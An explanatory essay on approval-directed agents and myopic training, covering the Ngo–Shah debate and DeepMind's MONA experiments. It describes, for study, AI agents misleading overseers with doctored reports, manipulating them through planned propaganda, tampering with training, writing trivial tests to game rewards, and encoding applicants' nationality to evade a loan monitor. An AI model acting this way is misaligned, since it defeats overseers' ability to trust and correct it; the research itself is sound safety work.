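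If the shop owner rates a pricing policy as soon as the assistant chooses it, her own view of the rival's identical assistant determines the prices. If she waits to see a month's takings before rating it, the assistant's view determines them, and it may start a price war she would have advised against.

So an agent rated on its actions inherits its overseer's consequentialism, including her way of calculating consequences. It doesn't need a model of boxes or predictors if it can predict her ratings some other way. An agent rated on results has to forecast those results itself and choose its actions by that forecast, which makes it a consequentialist optimizer in the sense used here.

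This result doesn't show that approval-directed agents are not consequentialists. In every row of the table, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility by either the overseer's or the agent's calculation. In most everyday decisions, the causal and evidential calculations agree, so the agent would do the same thing in all four rows. Newcomb's problem shows whose reasoning decides the action because the two calculations disagree there. The proof also doesn't cover how the agent predicts the ratings, so it leaves open whether the predictor contains a search of its own.

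### What the model leaves out

Oesterheld assumes that the agent and the overseer share a probability distribution, so the agent makes no systematic errors in predicting ratings. Only some of his results would hold if the agent made large errors. With a causal overseer who rates by the action alone, the two ratings are 500,000 and 501,000, so an agent that overestimates the rating for one box by just over 1,000 makes the wrong choice. With an evidential overseer, the error would have to be almost 800,000.

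He also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Suppose the assistant has learned that the usual supplier is about to go bankrupt, but the owner hasn't. If she rates orders when the assistant places them, she will prefer that supplier, and an assistant that predicts this will order from it. If she rates orders by what arrives, the assistant has a reason to switch.

The agent can't manipulate anybody in this model. Its action can change the world but not how the overseer turns her knowledge into a rating, so the model has no equivalent of the hack that gives Hugh alien values. Forging a bank statement wouldn't help either, because the overseer knows which action the agent took and would discount the statement. Her estimate would then depend on the action, so the proof for ratings based on the money would no longer apply.

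The model covers a single decision, or a policy that the agent chooses once. Oesterheld is interested in copies, but the model excludes correlations that arise purely because two programs run the same code, since ordinary causal diagrams can't represent them. He expects the results to hold in the cases the model leaves out.

Finally, the agent starts with a finished model of the world and a known decision theory, whereas someone has to find out which decision theory a trained system follows. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. The set has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 that test a language model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. But a model may not act on its recommendations when it is pursuing a rating.

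In 2021, Oesterheld and three co-authors, including Bell and Linsefors, studied what training itself produces in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They consider agents that learn Q-values from experience, as in Q-learning, and take the action with the highest value more and more often. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action in that policy is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy.

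In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5, the opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the predictor knows only the probability $x$ that the agent takes just the opaque box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability $x$, so taking only that box earns $10x$ on average and taking both earns $10x + 5$. Taking both looks better by 5 whatever $x$ is, so the only policy the agent can settle on is to take both every time. It then earns 5 per round, while an agent that always took only the opaque box would earn 10.

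If the predictor guessed each individual choice with 90% accuracy, as in the usual version, the same kind of learner would learn to take one box because doing so has a higher average reward. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomize its choices while its source code reveals the probabilities. Even in their version, the learner would learn to take one box if an overseer rated only the action, giving 10 for one box and 5 for both, because the predictor would no longer affect the rewards.

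## 2020: Whether training on approval differs from training on reward

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem shows that the kind of feedback can change what an agent learns. In 2020, Ngo argued that the kind of feedback matters much less for safety than many researchers hoped. He was writing about myopic training, which reinforces each action using only the feedback given for that action. Ngo thought this would make agents much harder to train, and he could find no clear safety benefit. Shah, Turner, Demski and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger all replied.

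### Approval as a Q-function

A myopic learner has a discount factor of 0, so the shop owner's rating of a discount offer has to account for the orders she expects to follow. Ngo writes this rating as $M(s,a)$, where $M$ is the approval function, which depends on the situation and the action but not on what actually happens afterwards. He counts the agent's thoughts at each step as part of its action, so the overseer can rate those too. He treats imitation as a special case where the rating measures how closely the agent matches what the overseer would do.

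Suppose the owner's ratings are perfect, so that $M$ is the optimal Q-function for a reward that captures everything she wants. For the earlier discount offer, an ordinary learner receives −10 and then 100, and must learn that the offer was worth 80. A myopic learner receives 80 immediately. But both need to estimate Q-values in situations they haven't seen, and forecasting the orders may be the best way to do so. Ngo concludes that both kinds of training reinforce the same planning.

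He also shows that every approval function is the optimal Q-function of some reward. If $s'$ is the state that follows, an optimal Q-function satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Putting $M$ in place of $Q^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An ordinary learner with this reward ends up preferring the same actions as a myopic learner with the ratings $M$. Ngo admitted that the reward can be hard to calculate when there are infinitely many actions, since nobody can check them all to find the maximum. He expected that anyone able to produce good ratings could approximate it very closely.

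### One choice under four kinds of training

A small invented example shows what this equivalence covers. This week the shop assistant can either send the discount offer (action $a$) or change the sales report to leave out returned goods (action $b$). The owner rates $a$ 0.6, and will then rate the best action next week 0.5. She thinks $b$ is harmless tidying and rates it 0.3, but next week the report misleads her into thinking that sales have jumped, and she rates the assistant's best action 1.0. Nothing happens after that, and $\gamma = 0.9$ wherever later feedback counts.

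| How training uses the ratings | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: each rating reinforces only its own action | 0.6 | 0.3 | $a$ |
| Ordinary: the ratings serve as rewards | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.2 | $b$ |
| Ordinary: Ngo's converted rewards | 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.6 | −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.3 | $a$ |
| Myopic: the overseer waits, then adds the discounted later rating to the first | 1.05 | 1.2 | $b$ |

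Ngo's formula gives a first reward of 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.15 for $a$ and 0.3 − 0.9 × 1.0 = −0.6 for $b$. The formula subtracts in advance the value of any high ratings that an action makes possible, so the agent gains nothing by misleading the owner.

The equivalence holds, but not between all ordinary training and all myopic training. In the table, each kind of training appears twice, and the agent learns $a$ once and $b$ once. The agent learns to doctor the report whenever the rating the owner gives after being misled counts in favour of the action that misled her. This can happen because the algorithm credits the earlier action with the rating or because the owner does so herself, so the result depends on how she produces her ratings.

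The conversion also requires the developers to know how the owner will rate the agent next week. Suppose they calculate the rewards in advance and don't realize that the report will mislead her. They expect next week's best rating to be 0.5 after either action, so they give $b$ a first reward of 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. The agent then earns −0.15 + 0.9 = 0.75 from $b$ and 0.6 from $a$, and it learns $b$. The conversion protects the owner only if the developers subtract the rating she will actually give, including any mistakes she makes. Myopic training (the first row) doesn't require this knowledge, because next week's rating has no effect on the first action.

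A simpler way to make the ratings safe to add up is to score every action against the best one available at the time, so that the best action in any state scores 0 and the others score less. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study such scores in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, and prove that an agent which adds them up chooses the same actions as one that looks only at the present score. In the example, $a$ scores 0, $b$ scores −0.3, and next week's best action scores 0 in either case, so the agent learns $a$. The best possible total is 0 from every state, so the agent has no reason to steer towards one state rather than another.

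Scores learned from people's preferences have this property only approximately. If the best scores differ from 0, a loop of actions that returns to its starting point may have a positive total, and an agent that adds up its scores without discounting will repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task. Knox and colleagues trained agents 1,080 times in 90 small simulated grids, and compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the best-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 cases. In 73 of those, one could predict which did better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether a good agent should finish the task.

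Knox and colleagues also point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar chatbots had treated each reply as a complete task when training on human preferences, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. They say this decision was unexplained but makes sense if people's preferences already reflect how good a reply is for the rest of the conversation. Something close to myopic training, with a whole reply as the action, was therefore already in wide use.

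### What the overseer has to know

Ngo's main practical complaint was that myopic training demands too much of the overseer. The developers of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, could reward it for winning and let it work out which moves led to wins. To train it on approval, they would have had to understand the advantages of each move before the program did. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

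Actions are much easier to rate once their results are known. It is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it. If the assistant emails a supplier and the owner can't tell whether the email is any good, ordinary training lets her give it 0 and then reward the assistant when a helpful answer arrives. The algorithm passes the credit back to the email. Under myopic training she has to rate the email immediately. Ngo expected most training to take place in simulations, where it is easy to find out what happens next. After an agent was in use, developers could still reward it for actions it had taken a week or a month earlier.

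He granted that decades-long plans need predicted feedback under any method, and that an agent that only proposes high-level ideas, such as scientific theories, loses less from immediate ratings. He also said that myopic training would look more competitive if passing credit back over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck.

Shah agreed that training on approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly, but they can't. Somebody has to predict the long-term effects of actions, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one. Ordinary training leaves that prediction to the agent. Shah didn't trust an agent to choose by what people consider good, so he wanted the overseer to make the prediction, with the agent's help if necessary.

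He also saw no reason to carry out Ngo's conversion. Ratings tell the agent which action deserves the credit, and turning them into rewards discards that information, so the agent has to work it out again. A developer with ratings could train a model to predict them, which is easier than Q-learning because the target stays fixed. Ngo accepted that myopic training would do better after the bare conversion, but he thought ordinary training would do better once overseers used later rewards to correct their mistakes. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an owner who rated an email 0.4 and decides one step later that it deserved 0.9 can add a reward of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, to make up the difference. But a misled owner can make the same kind of correction in favour of whatever misled her.

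Shah's answer to the AlphaGo example was to make the overseer stronger than the agent. In iterated amplification, the scheme Christiano developed for training such agents, a person who works with several copies of the current agent oversees the next one. The team is slow but more capable than its members, and the new agent learns to do quickly what the team would approve of. In another scheme, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Shah suggested treating the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater. An agent could then outperform any unaided person without outperforming its overseer. It could still surprise people, but only with strategies its overseer would have come up with.

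Shah conceded that approval training probably has little or no advantage if someone wants an agent more capable than its overseer. Ngo replied that he had also been thinking mainly of overseers more intelligent than their agents. He thought the answer depended on what happens inside amplification, which he needed to think about more.

### Whether people rate by consequences

Shah thought the main disagreement was whether people can give approval other than by estimating how good an action's consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed that this was the main issue. The first premise of the objection to approval-directed agents is that people can give approval only in this way.

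Ngo held that people naturally think in terms of outcomes and are bad at scoring things step by step. An overseer who wants a competitive agent will have to rate unfamiliar strategies, and he expected her to do this by predicting each one's outcome and judging how good it would be. She would then be calculating a reward in her head and converting it into a Q-value, so she might as well wait and look at the actual outcome.

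Shah said this didn't match his experience at all. He thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes.

Some evidence on how people give feedback supports both of them. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues compared two models of people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour. A model based on how far each stretch departs from the best decisions fit those preferences better than one based on the reward collected along the way. Suppose agents lose 1 point for every step. One takes two steps towards its goal, while another takes two steps away from it. Both have lost 2 points, but the second has also added two steps to its journey, so it is 4 points worse off than if it had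 walked towards the goal. Knox and colleagues expect their readers to prefer the first agent. Farquhar and colleagues cite another study, which found that human feedback often reflects foresight.

People therefore seem to find it natural to rate an action as a good or bad move, as Shah said. But walking away from the goal is a bad move because of where it leads, as Ngo said. In the organ example, by contrast, the rating depends on the act itself. An overseer who usually rates actions by their consequences, but vetoes certain acts regardless, will train an agent to plan within limits. Whether those limits cover the dangerous acts depends on which acts she vetoes.

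### How far a small error spreads

Shah's main argument for approval was that a small error in a reward can give an agent a reason to cause a catastrophe, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but approval almost never does unless the overseer thinks those are the right actions. He mentioned a well-known agent that played a boat-racing game and circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating its actions one by one would not have approved of that.

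Some arithmetic shows what is right about this. Suppose every number the overseer enters is within 0.01 of the correct one. If the numbers are estimates of Q-values and the agent looks only at the present one, it never takes an action more than 0.02 worse than the best available. If the numbers are rewards and the agent adds them up with $\gamma = 0.99$, the errors along a single course of action can come to

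$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1.$$

The agent may then overvalue a bad course by 1 and undervalue a good one by 1, so its first action can be up to 2 worse than the best. But a myopic agent that loses 0.02 at every step can also lose a discounted total of 2. In this example, approval limits how much damage any one action can do, which gives the overseer more chances to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the largest possible total loss.

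Ngo doubted that errors in approval would stay small. He objected to measuring an error by how many situations it affects, because one small fault in how an overseer rates can distort many of her ratings.

Ngo also questioned the contrast between approval functions and simple rewards. An agent that gets a point for each berry it collects has a reason to acquire resources. But the simplest useful approval function would rate each action by how many berries the overseer expects it to lead to, and an agent trained on those ratings would learn to acquire resources too. Ngo said that most approval functions are harmless, but that this is no advantage if none of the harmless ones describe the behaviour people want.

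Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo's standing answer to this kind of reply was that a person giving rewards could penalize unauthorized power-seeking just as well, if she was equally able to notice it. Turner thought this was probably the crux but had no time to reply. Ngo granted that myopic training forces an overseer to keep watching, because the agent learns nothing without her ratings, but he doubted that anyone would accept such a large drawback just to keep supervisors attentive.

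### Tampering with the training process

As Ngo said, ratings and converted rewards are equivalent only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If an ordinary learner finds a way to raise its feedback at certain steps, it will try to reach those steps, which can change everything it does beforehand. A myopic learner will learn that tampering raises its feedback in situations where tampering is possible, but it has no systematic reason to bring those situations about.

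Ngo thought this advantage would matter little in practice. Even basic precautions would make it hard for an agent to find and change the code that trains it, so it was very unlikely to do so through random exploration. An agent that tampered with the code would do so because it understood the situation and already wanted to. To benefit from the change, it would also have to keep people from switching it off. The task was therefore to prevent those intentions from forming, and he didn't expect myopic training to help much. He called this part of his argument very speculative.

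The part about random exploration has held up least well. Language models already know a lot about files and programs when this kind of training begins, so a model with access to its own tests could try changing them without any long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues list tampering among the behaviours that other researchers had demonstrated in language models by 2025. If training then rewards an early, half-accidental attempt at tampering, an ordinary learner will also learn the steps that lead up to it, which is the difference Ngo had set aside.

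### A novel written one paragraph at a time

An agent can manipulate its overseer without access to the code, and it might gradually discover how. A little flattery earns a little more reward, training reinforces the flattery, and the agent's long-term goals change accordingly. Ngo found this somewhat persuasive as an argument against ordinary training, but he leaned towards thinking that a myopic agent good enough to compete would have the same problem.

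In his example, developers train an agent to write bestselling novels. They let it write only one paragraph at a time, assuming that a single paragraph can't manipulate anyone. The agent plans a whole novel that happens to contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda, and writes the first paragraph. The overseer has to rate that paragraph by how much it contributes to a bestseller, so she predicts how the book will continue. Her prediction includes the propaganda, or something very like it, which influences her slightly, and she rates the paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces planning to manipulate her, even though no later rating affects the first paragraph.

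One answer is that the overseer could predict that propaganda is coming without working out what it says. Ngo replied that the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer has to understand it well enough to judge whether it does. She also can't just refuse to be influenced, because the argument concerns manipulation she doesn't recognize.

The overseer's predictions might also be too vague to reproduce the persuasive passages. Ngo replied that they would then be too vague for other purposes, such as overseeing the construction of a rocket in a simulation. She can't approve of the agent making particular nuts and bolts unless she knows months ahead that the rocket will need them. Engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so he thought her predictions were unlikely to be precise enough for rockets but too vague for propaganda.

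This is the most worrying of Ngo's examples for approval-directed agents, because the overseer is influenced through her own foresight. It resembles the 2018 objection to Christiano's proposal, in which a description of an action brainwashes the simulated Hugh while he reads it. But the example depends on the overseer rating each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. An engineer can approve of a bolt because it meets a standard, without picturing the launch, and an editor can approve of a paragraph because it is clear and makes her want to read on. If most good ratings come from such standards, as Shah thought, an overseer can supervise detailed work without reconstructing the agent's whole plan, but her standards will limit how good the agent can be at long projects.

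### Many separate judgements

Turner doubted that a series of approved actions would add up to a dangerous plan. He compared an agent that maximizes a reward for his having a fun day with an agent that takes the actions he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world, without giving him much fun. The second would have some instrumental subgoals, since he wouldn't approve of actions that broke the agent. But for it to seize power, many "quasi-independently predicted approval judgments" would all have to favour the steps of one dangerous plan. He thought this quite possible but was not convinced that it would happen.

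Ngo denied that the judgements were anything like independent, because Turner would ask of every action whether it leads to a fun adventure. Related mistakes can make an overseer much more likely to approve a dangerous plan. Suppose the plan has ten steps, and the overseer has a 50% chance of wrongly giving each one her top rating. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten steps get through is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If they all come from a single false belief that she has a 50% chance of holding, the chance is 50%. The sales report in the earlier example causes related mistakes, because everything she rates afterwards depends on it.

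Turner also asked why manipulation should lead to power-seeking, since an agent can manipulate somebody without gaining much power. Ngo replied that, even without manipulation, an overseer who wants a competitive agent has to approve of actions that help it reach valuable states, and gaining power generally helps it do that. This is the inherited power-seeking that Shah described in agents that imitate people.

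Turner argued against the equivalence itself, using an argument like the one Shah had made with his twitching robot. If a computer gives every action a fixed random rating, the agent behaves arbitrarily, but Ngo's formula still provides a reward that this agent maximizes. The formula therefore gives no information about danger until somebody specifies how the overseer arrives at her ratings.

Turner thought that the best policies for the approval people would really give might include short-term manipulation but were unlikely to include long-term power-seeking. He was less sure what training would produce. He thought that any useful reward signal then available might plausibly lead a network to learn instrumental subgoals, and that this might also be true of myopic training.

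### Imitating the overseer instead of pleasing her

Hubinger objected to the novel example, arguing that some myopic training never requires anyone to judge the consequences of the agent's actions. His counterexample was an agent that learns to imitate HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealized overseer that Christiano had devised. In HCH, a person answers a question after asking copies of herself smaller questions, and those copies can consult further copies, and so on. Training compares the agent's answer with HCH's and adjusts the agent to reduce the difference.

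In the novel example, HCH would write its own opening paragraph, and the agent would be scored on how closely its paragraph matched. Nobody has to imagine how the agent would continue, so the agent's plan to add propaganda later can't affect the score. HCH may well think about what sells books when it writes, but it is then judging its own paragraph, not the agent's. Hubinger thought such an agent could be good at long projects without having any goal about long-term results. Ngo called this reasonable and added a note about it to his essay, though he doubted that this kind of imitation would compete with other methods.

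One correspondent asked Hubinger what would make training produce an agent that thinks "write what HCH would write here" rather than one that thinks "write a bestseller". If HCH is trying to write a bestseller, the imitator has to reason about bestsellers too, and the two agents may produce the same paragraphs. Hubinger pointed to cases where they would behave differently. If the system being imitated has an odd habit, an imitator will copy it, while an agent that pursues the goal directly will not. An agent that wants the smallest total error over many tasks might also give simpler answers than HCH would to make its job easier later, which the imitator has no reason to do. These are good tests of what an agent is doing, but they don't explain why training would produce the imitator.

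Hubinger also warned that Ngo's idea of letting HCH correct its earlier evaluations would turn imitation into approval. HCH would then be judging how good the agent's output was, and the argument that the agent ends up behaving like HCH would no longer apply.

### What a useful definition would have to do

By this point, the participants were using "myopic training" in several senses. Ngo defined it as training with a discount factor of 0. Hubinger's definition required that no human look at the agent's output during evaluation. He mentioned another definition, under which training must also not encourage an agent to cooperate with its past self.

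Demski thought a definition shouldn't rest on superficial features like these. A far-sighted reasoner can supply the ratings for a perfectly short-sighted learner, so one can't infer much about the whole system from the learner's discount factor. An agent that learns to imitate a Q-learner one action at a time does what the Q-learner does, including building whatever would help it fool a human judge. Demski saw no significant difference between the two, and this was the part of Ngo's criticism he agreed with. Hubinger replied that the training may be equivalent and still produce agents that differ internally, as the odd habit shows.

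Drawing on Shah, Demski also argued that a useful definition should pick out the training for which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. Whether imitating HCH meets that standard depends on the kind of error. Independent errors in HCH's answers to different questions would do little harm. But if one copy reached a false conclusion about human values and many others relied on it, the error would spread through the whole system, much as it can with ordinary rewards. Demski wasn't sure how to turn this standard into a definition.

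Several of the other disputes also depend on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, the dangerous plan Turner describes is unlikely and the small errors Shah describes stay small. The plan is much more likely if the mistakes share a cause. A discount factor of 0 removes one way for errors to combine, because later ratings no longer affect earlier actions, but it doesn't correct a false belief that distorts every rating at once.

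### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Participants widely agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, which is decision-making within an agent that doesn't aim at results beyond the present action. Shah accepted this from the start. He thought myopic cognition was not particularly likely in generally intelligent systems and didn't count it among the main benefits of approval. Turner realized during the exchange that he had been thinking about myopic cognition while Ngo was discussing myopic training. Hubinger cared much more about the cognition, which he saw as a way to prevent an agent from behaving well in training to serve a later aim. He found it quite plausible that ordinary training could produce myopic cognition too.

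A language model trained to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues note. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties. Models like GPT are not cognitively myopic, because they think about the future. Their training isn't value-myopic either, because it improves accuracy over a whole sequence, not only on the next word. But the training is blind to consequences, because the text a model learns from doesn't depend on what the model does. This is no longer true when developers train models on AI-written text.

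Nobody in the exchange had an exact definition of myopic cognition. Ngo thought people had some intuitive sense of what it looks like in human psychology, but were missing many details when they applied the idea to AI. Hubinger suggested that an agent thinks myopically if its goal concerns only its own output, and not what the output does in the world. *Open Problems with Myopia* agrees that myopic training isn't sufficient for myopic cognition, and says it's unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

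An approval-directed shop assistant may forecast next month's orders only to predict today's rating. Or it may have come to care about the orders themselves, because caring about them earned high ratings throughout its training. Myopic feedback doesn't reward it for accepting a lower rating today to get more orders later. But if high ratings and later orders never conflict in training, both kinds of assistant can earn the same ratings, so we can't use the feedback to tell them apart.

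Shah and Ngo still disagreed about whether overseers could supervise capable agents without estimating outcomes, and about whether approval made mistakes any less dangerous. Ngo recommended adding some myopic supervision to a largely ordinary training process. Farquhar and colleagues later answered his case against relying on myopic supervision, and trained agents that gained no foresight from optimization. Citing Ngo, they concede that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue schemes its training doesn't reward.

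## 2025: Experiments with short-sighted training on far-sighted approval

In January 2025, Google DeepMind published the first experiments that directly tested the dispute between Ngo and Shah. Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, trained agents using Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They described Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target and aimed to make the idea precise enough to test.

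### Two objectives

At step $i$ of a task that ends at step $T$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted later ones,

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

while MONA maximizes only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, $r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$. In ordinary training, an early action can get credit for a reward fifty steps later even if nobody understands how one led to the other. Under MONA, it gets credit for its later effects only if the overseer expects them to be useful.

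Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary training does not keep an agent inside that area. Many proposals for better oversight try to expand the range of strategies experts can understand, whereas MONA tries to keep the agent to strategies they already understand.

MONA's protection therefore comes partly from the limits of the overseer's foresight. The team proves that if $r^A$ equals the reward a perfect agent would go on to collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal under the ordinary objective, much as Ngo's equivalence implies. If the rewards contain a loophole, that policy exploits it. MONA helps only if the overseer doesn't foresee the reward from exploiting the loophole, or foresees it and disapproves.

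A reward hack is a way of scoring well that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. The shop assistant that left returned goods out of the sales report carried out a multi-step hack. The altered report itself earned a low rating, and without it the next week's work would have earned only an ordinary rating.

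A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings, so a step can be as short as one move on a grid or as long as a page of code. The team expects multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. A long series of steps can also lead to situations no human has seen. MONA addresses only multi-step hacks, and the team recommends combining it with other methods for single-step hacks.

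### What each agent gains by controlling

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns which parts of the future each agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The states form a row, with an arrow from each one to the next. Each action has an arrow to the state it produces, and each state has an arrow to its reward. The numbering differs slightly from the formulas above, because $s_i$ in the diagram is the state that action $a_i$ produces.

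In the two diagrams, the ordinary agent chooses $a_i$ to maximize all the rewards from $r_i$ to $r_T$, while the MONA agent chooses it to maximize only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$.

An agent has a control incentive on some part of the diagram if it could score higher by setting that part directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that part, to something the agent maximizes. The theorem then follows from tracing the arrows:

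- For the ordinary agent, the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ exists for every later step $j$. It therefore has an incentive to control all the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
- For the MONA agent, every such path runs from the action through $s_i$ and stops at one of the two present rewards. It has an incentive to control $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but none of the states or rewards from step $i+1$ onward.

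The MONA agent's action still affects later states. A discount offer changes next month's orders however a developer trained the assistant that sent it. But those orders don't affect the present rating, so the assistant gets no reward now for changing them, beyond any credit the owner already gives in her rating.

The result depends mostly on the diagram's assumption that later states have no arrow to $r_i^A$. An overseer who waited to see what happened would add such an arrow and restore the incentive. Even under this assumption, the agent still has an incentive to control $r_i^A$ itself, for example by making the overseer think an action is more useful than it is. The theorem is also about the training objective, so it can't establish what a trained network will do.

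### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In each comparison, they gave both agents the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. Two of the environments used language models on two-step tasks. For MONA, the team split each of these tasks into two one-step tasks before updating the model.

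In the coding environment, the agent reads a programming problem in ordinary English and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program to solve the problem. The program earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how many of the agent's tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The setup imitates a future in which developers can't check an AI system's work without the system's help.

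An automatic rater gives each test 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. This scale doesn't reward tests for covering different cases. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

The agent and the rater were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Because the model could already solve most such problems, the team told the agent it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They thought the instruction might have subtly affected its learning. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation, each with at least ten reliable tests that the agent never saw.

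The team ran each kind of training ten times with different random seeds, for about 1,500 training steps per run. The ordinary agents earned more reward during training than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as measured by the hidden tests.

The difference appeared gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent made fewer obvious mistakes. But on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, an ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while a MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

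The same feedback can lead to either result. Suppose, for example, that the rater slightly prefers thorough tests but that the agent's program passes only 70% of them.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary training compares | MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 | 0.095 |
| One trivial test, repeated | 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 | 0.090 |

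Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make the next reward easy to earn. MONA leaves the next reward out when it updates the agent's test-writing, so the rater's slight preference determines which tests the agent learns to write. The shop assistant's two ways of learning from its owner's ratings differed in the same way. This result doesn't contradict Ngo's equivalence, because nobody converted the ratings into the rewards his formula requires. But a developer who adds up step-by-step ratings without converting them can get an agent that sets up its own later success.

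The table depends on the rater preferring thorough tests. In June 2025, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the interviewer Daniel Filan questioned whether the coding result also depended on that preference. A trivial test is correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should give it full marks, and it is also the shortest and simplest test to write. Filan therefore saw no reason in MONA's objective for the agent to avoid trivial tests, and suspected that the result came from the biases of the rater and the model.

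Lindner, one of MONA's developers, partly agreed. He expected that with a rater that checked only correctness, the agent would keep its initial habit of writing varied tests, since nothing would push it towards trivial ones. But he thought the result was probably mainly due to the rater slightly favouring comprehensive tests, although it had been told to check correctness. The team hadn't run the experiment with a rater that checked only correctness. Lindner considered the biased rater a reasonable stand-in for a person, who may not know which tests are best but would find it odd to see the same one ten times.

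He also pointed out that both kinds of agent had the same rater but only the ordinary agents learned the multi-step hack, so the rater's biases alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that credit assignment matters, but Filan's objection still identifies a limit of MONA. If both rows of the table had the same reward for tests, ordinary training would still favour trivial tests by about 0.3, while MONA would be indifferent. If the rater preferred short tests, MONA would favour trivial tests too. MONA removes the later reward for preparing a hack, but it still depends on the overseer rating that preparation no higher than honest work.

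### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second environment tests whether an agent will get around a monitor. The agent summarizes the relevant facts of a fictional loan application, then accepts or rejects the application after reading only its own summary. The designers don't want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary.

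Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that breaking this rule would give an advantage. They first labelled each application "accept" or "reject" according to whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then assigned each applicant a nationality based entirely on the label. As a result, whether income exceeds expenses correctly predicts 70% of the labels, while nationality predicts all of them.

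The agent earns 1 for a decision that matches the label and −1 for one that doesn't. An agent that always goes by cash flow has an average reward of

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

which is the most it can expect without using nationality. An agent that always goes by nationality earns 1. The monitor, a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, rates each summary from 0 to 10 for direct or indirect references to nationality, and the agent loses a tenth of that rating.

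The team trained five seeds of each kind for about 30,000 steps. The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4, while the ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality. Yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1 for both kinds. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality indirectly through their wording of the summaries.

To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality in each application but kept everything else, including the label, the same. The reward of an agent that goes purely by nationality would fall from 1 to −1, while that of an agent that ignores nationality would stay the same. The ordinary agents' rewards dropped sharply, and the MONA agents' rewards hardly changed. Nationality was therefore affecting the ordinary agents' decisions, regardless of what appeared to be in their summaries.

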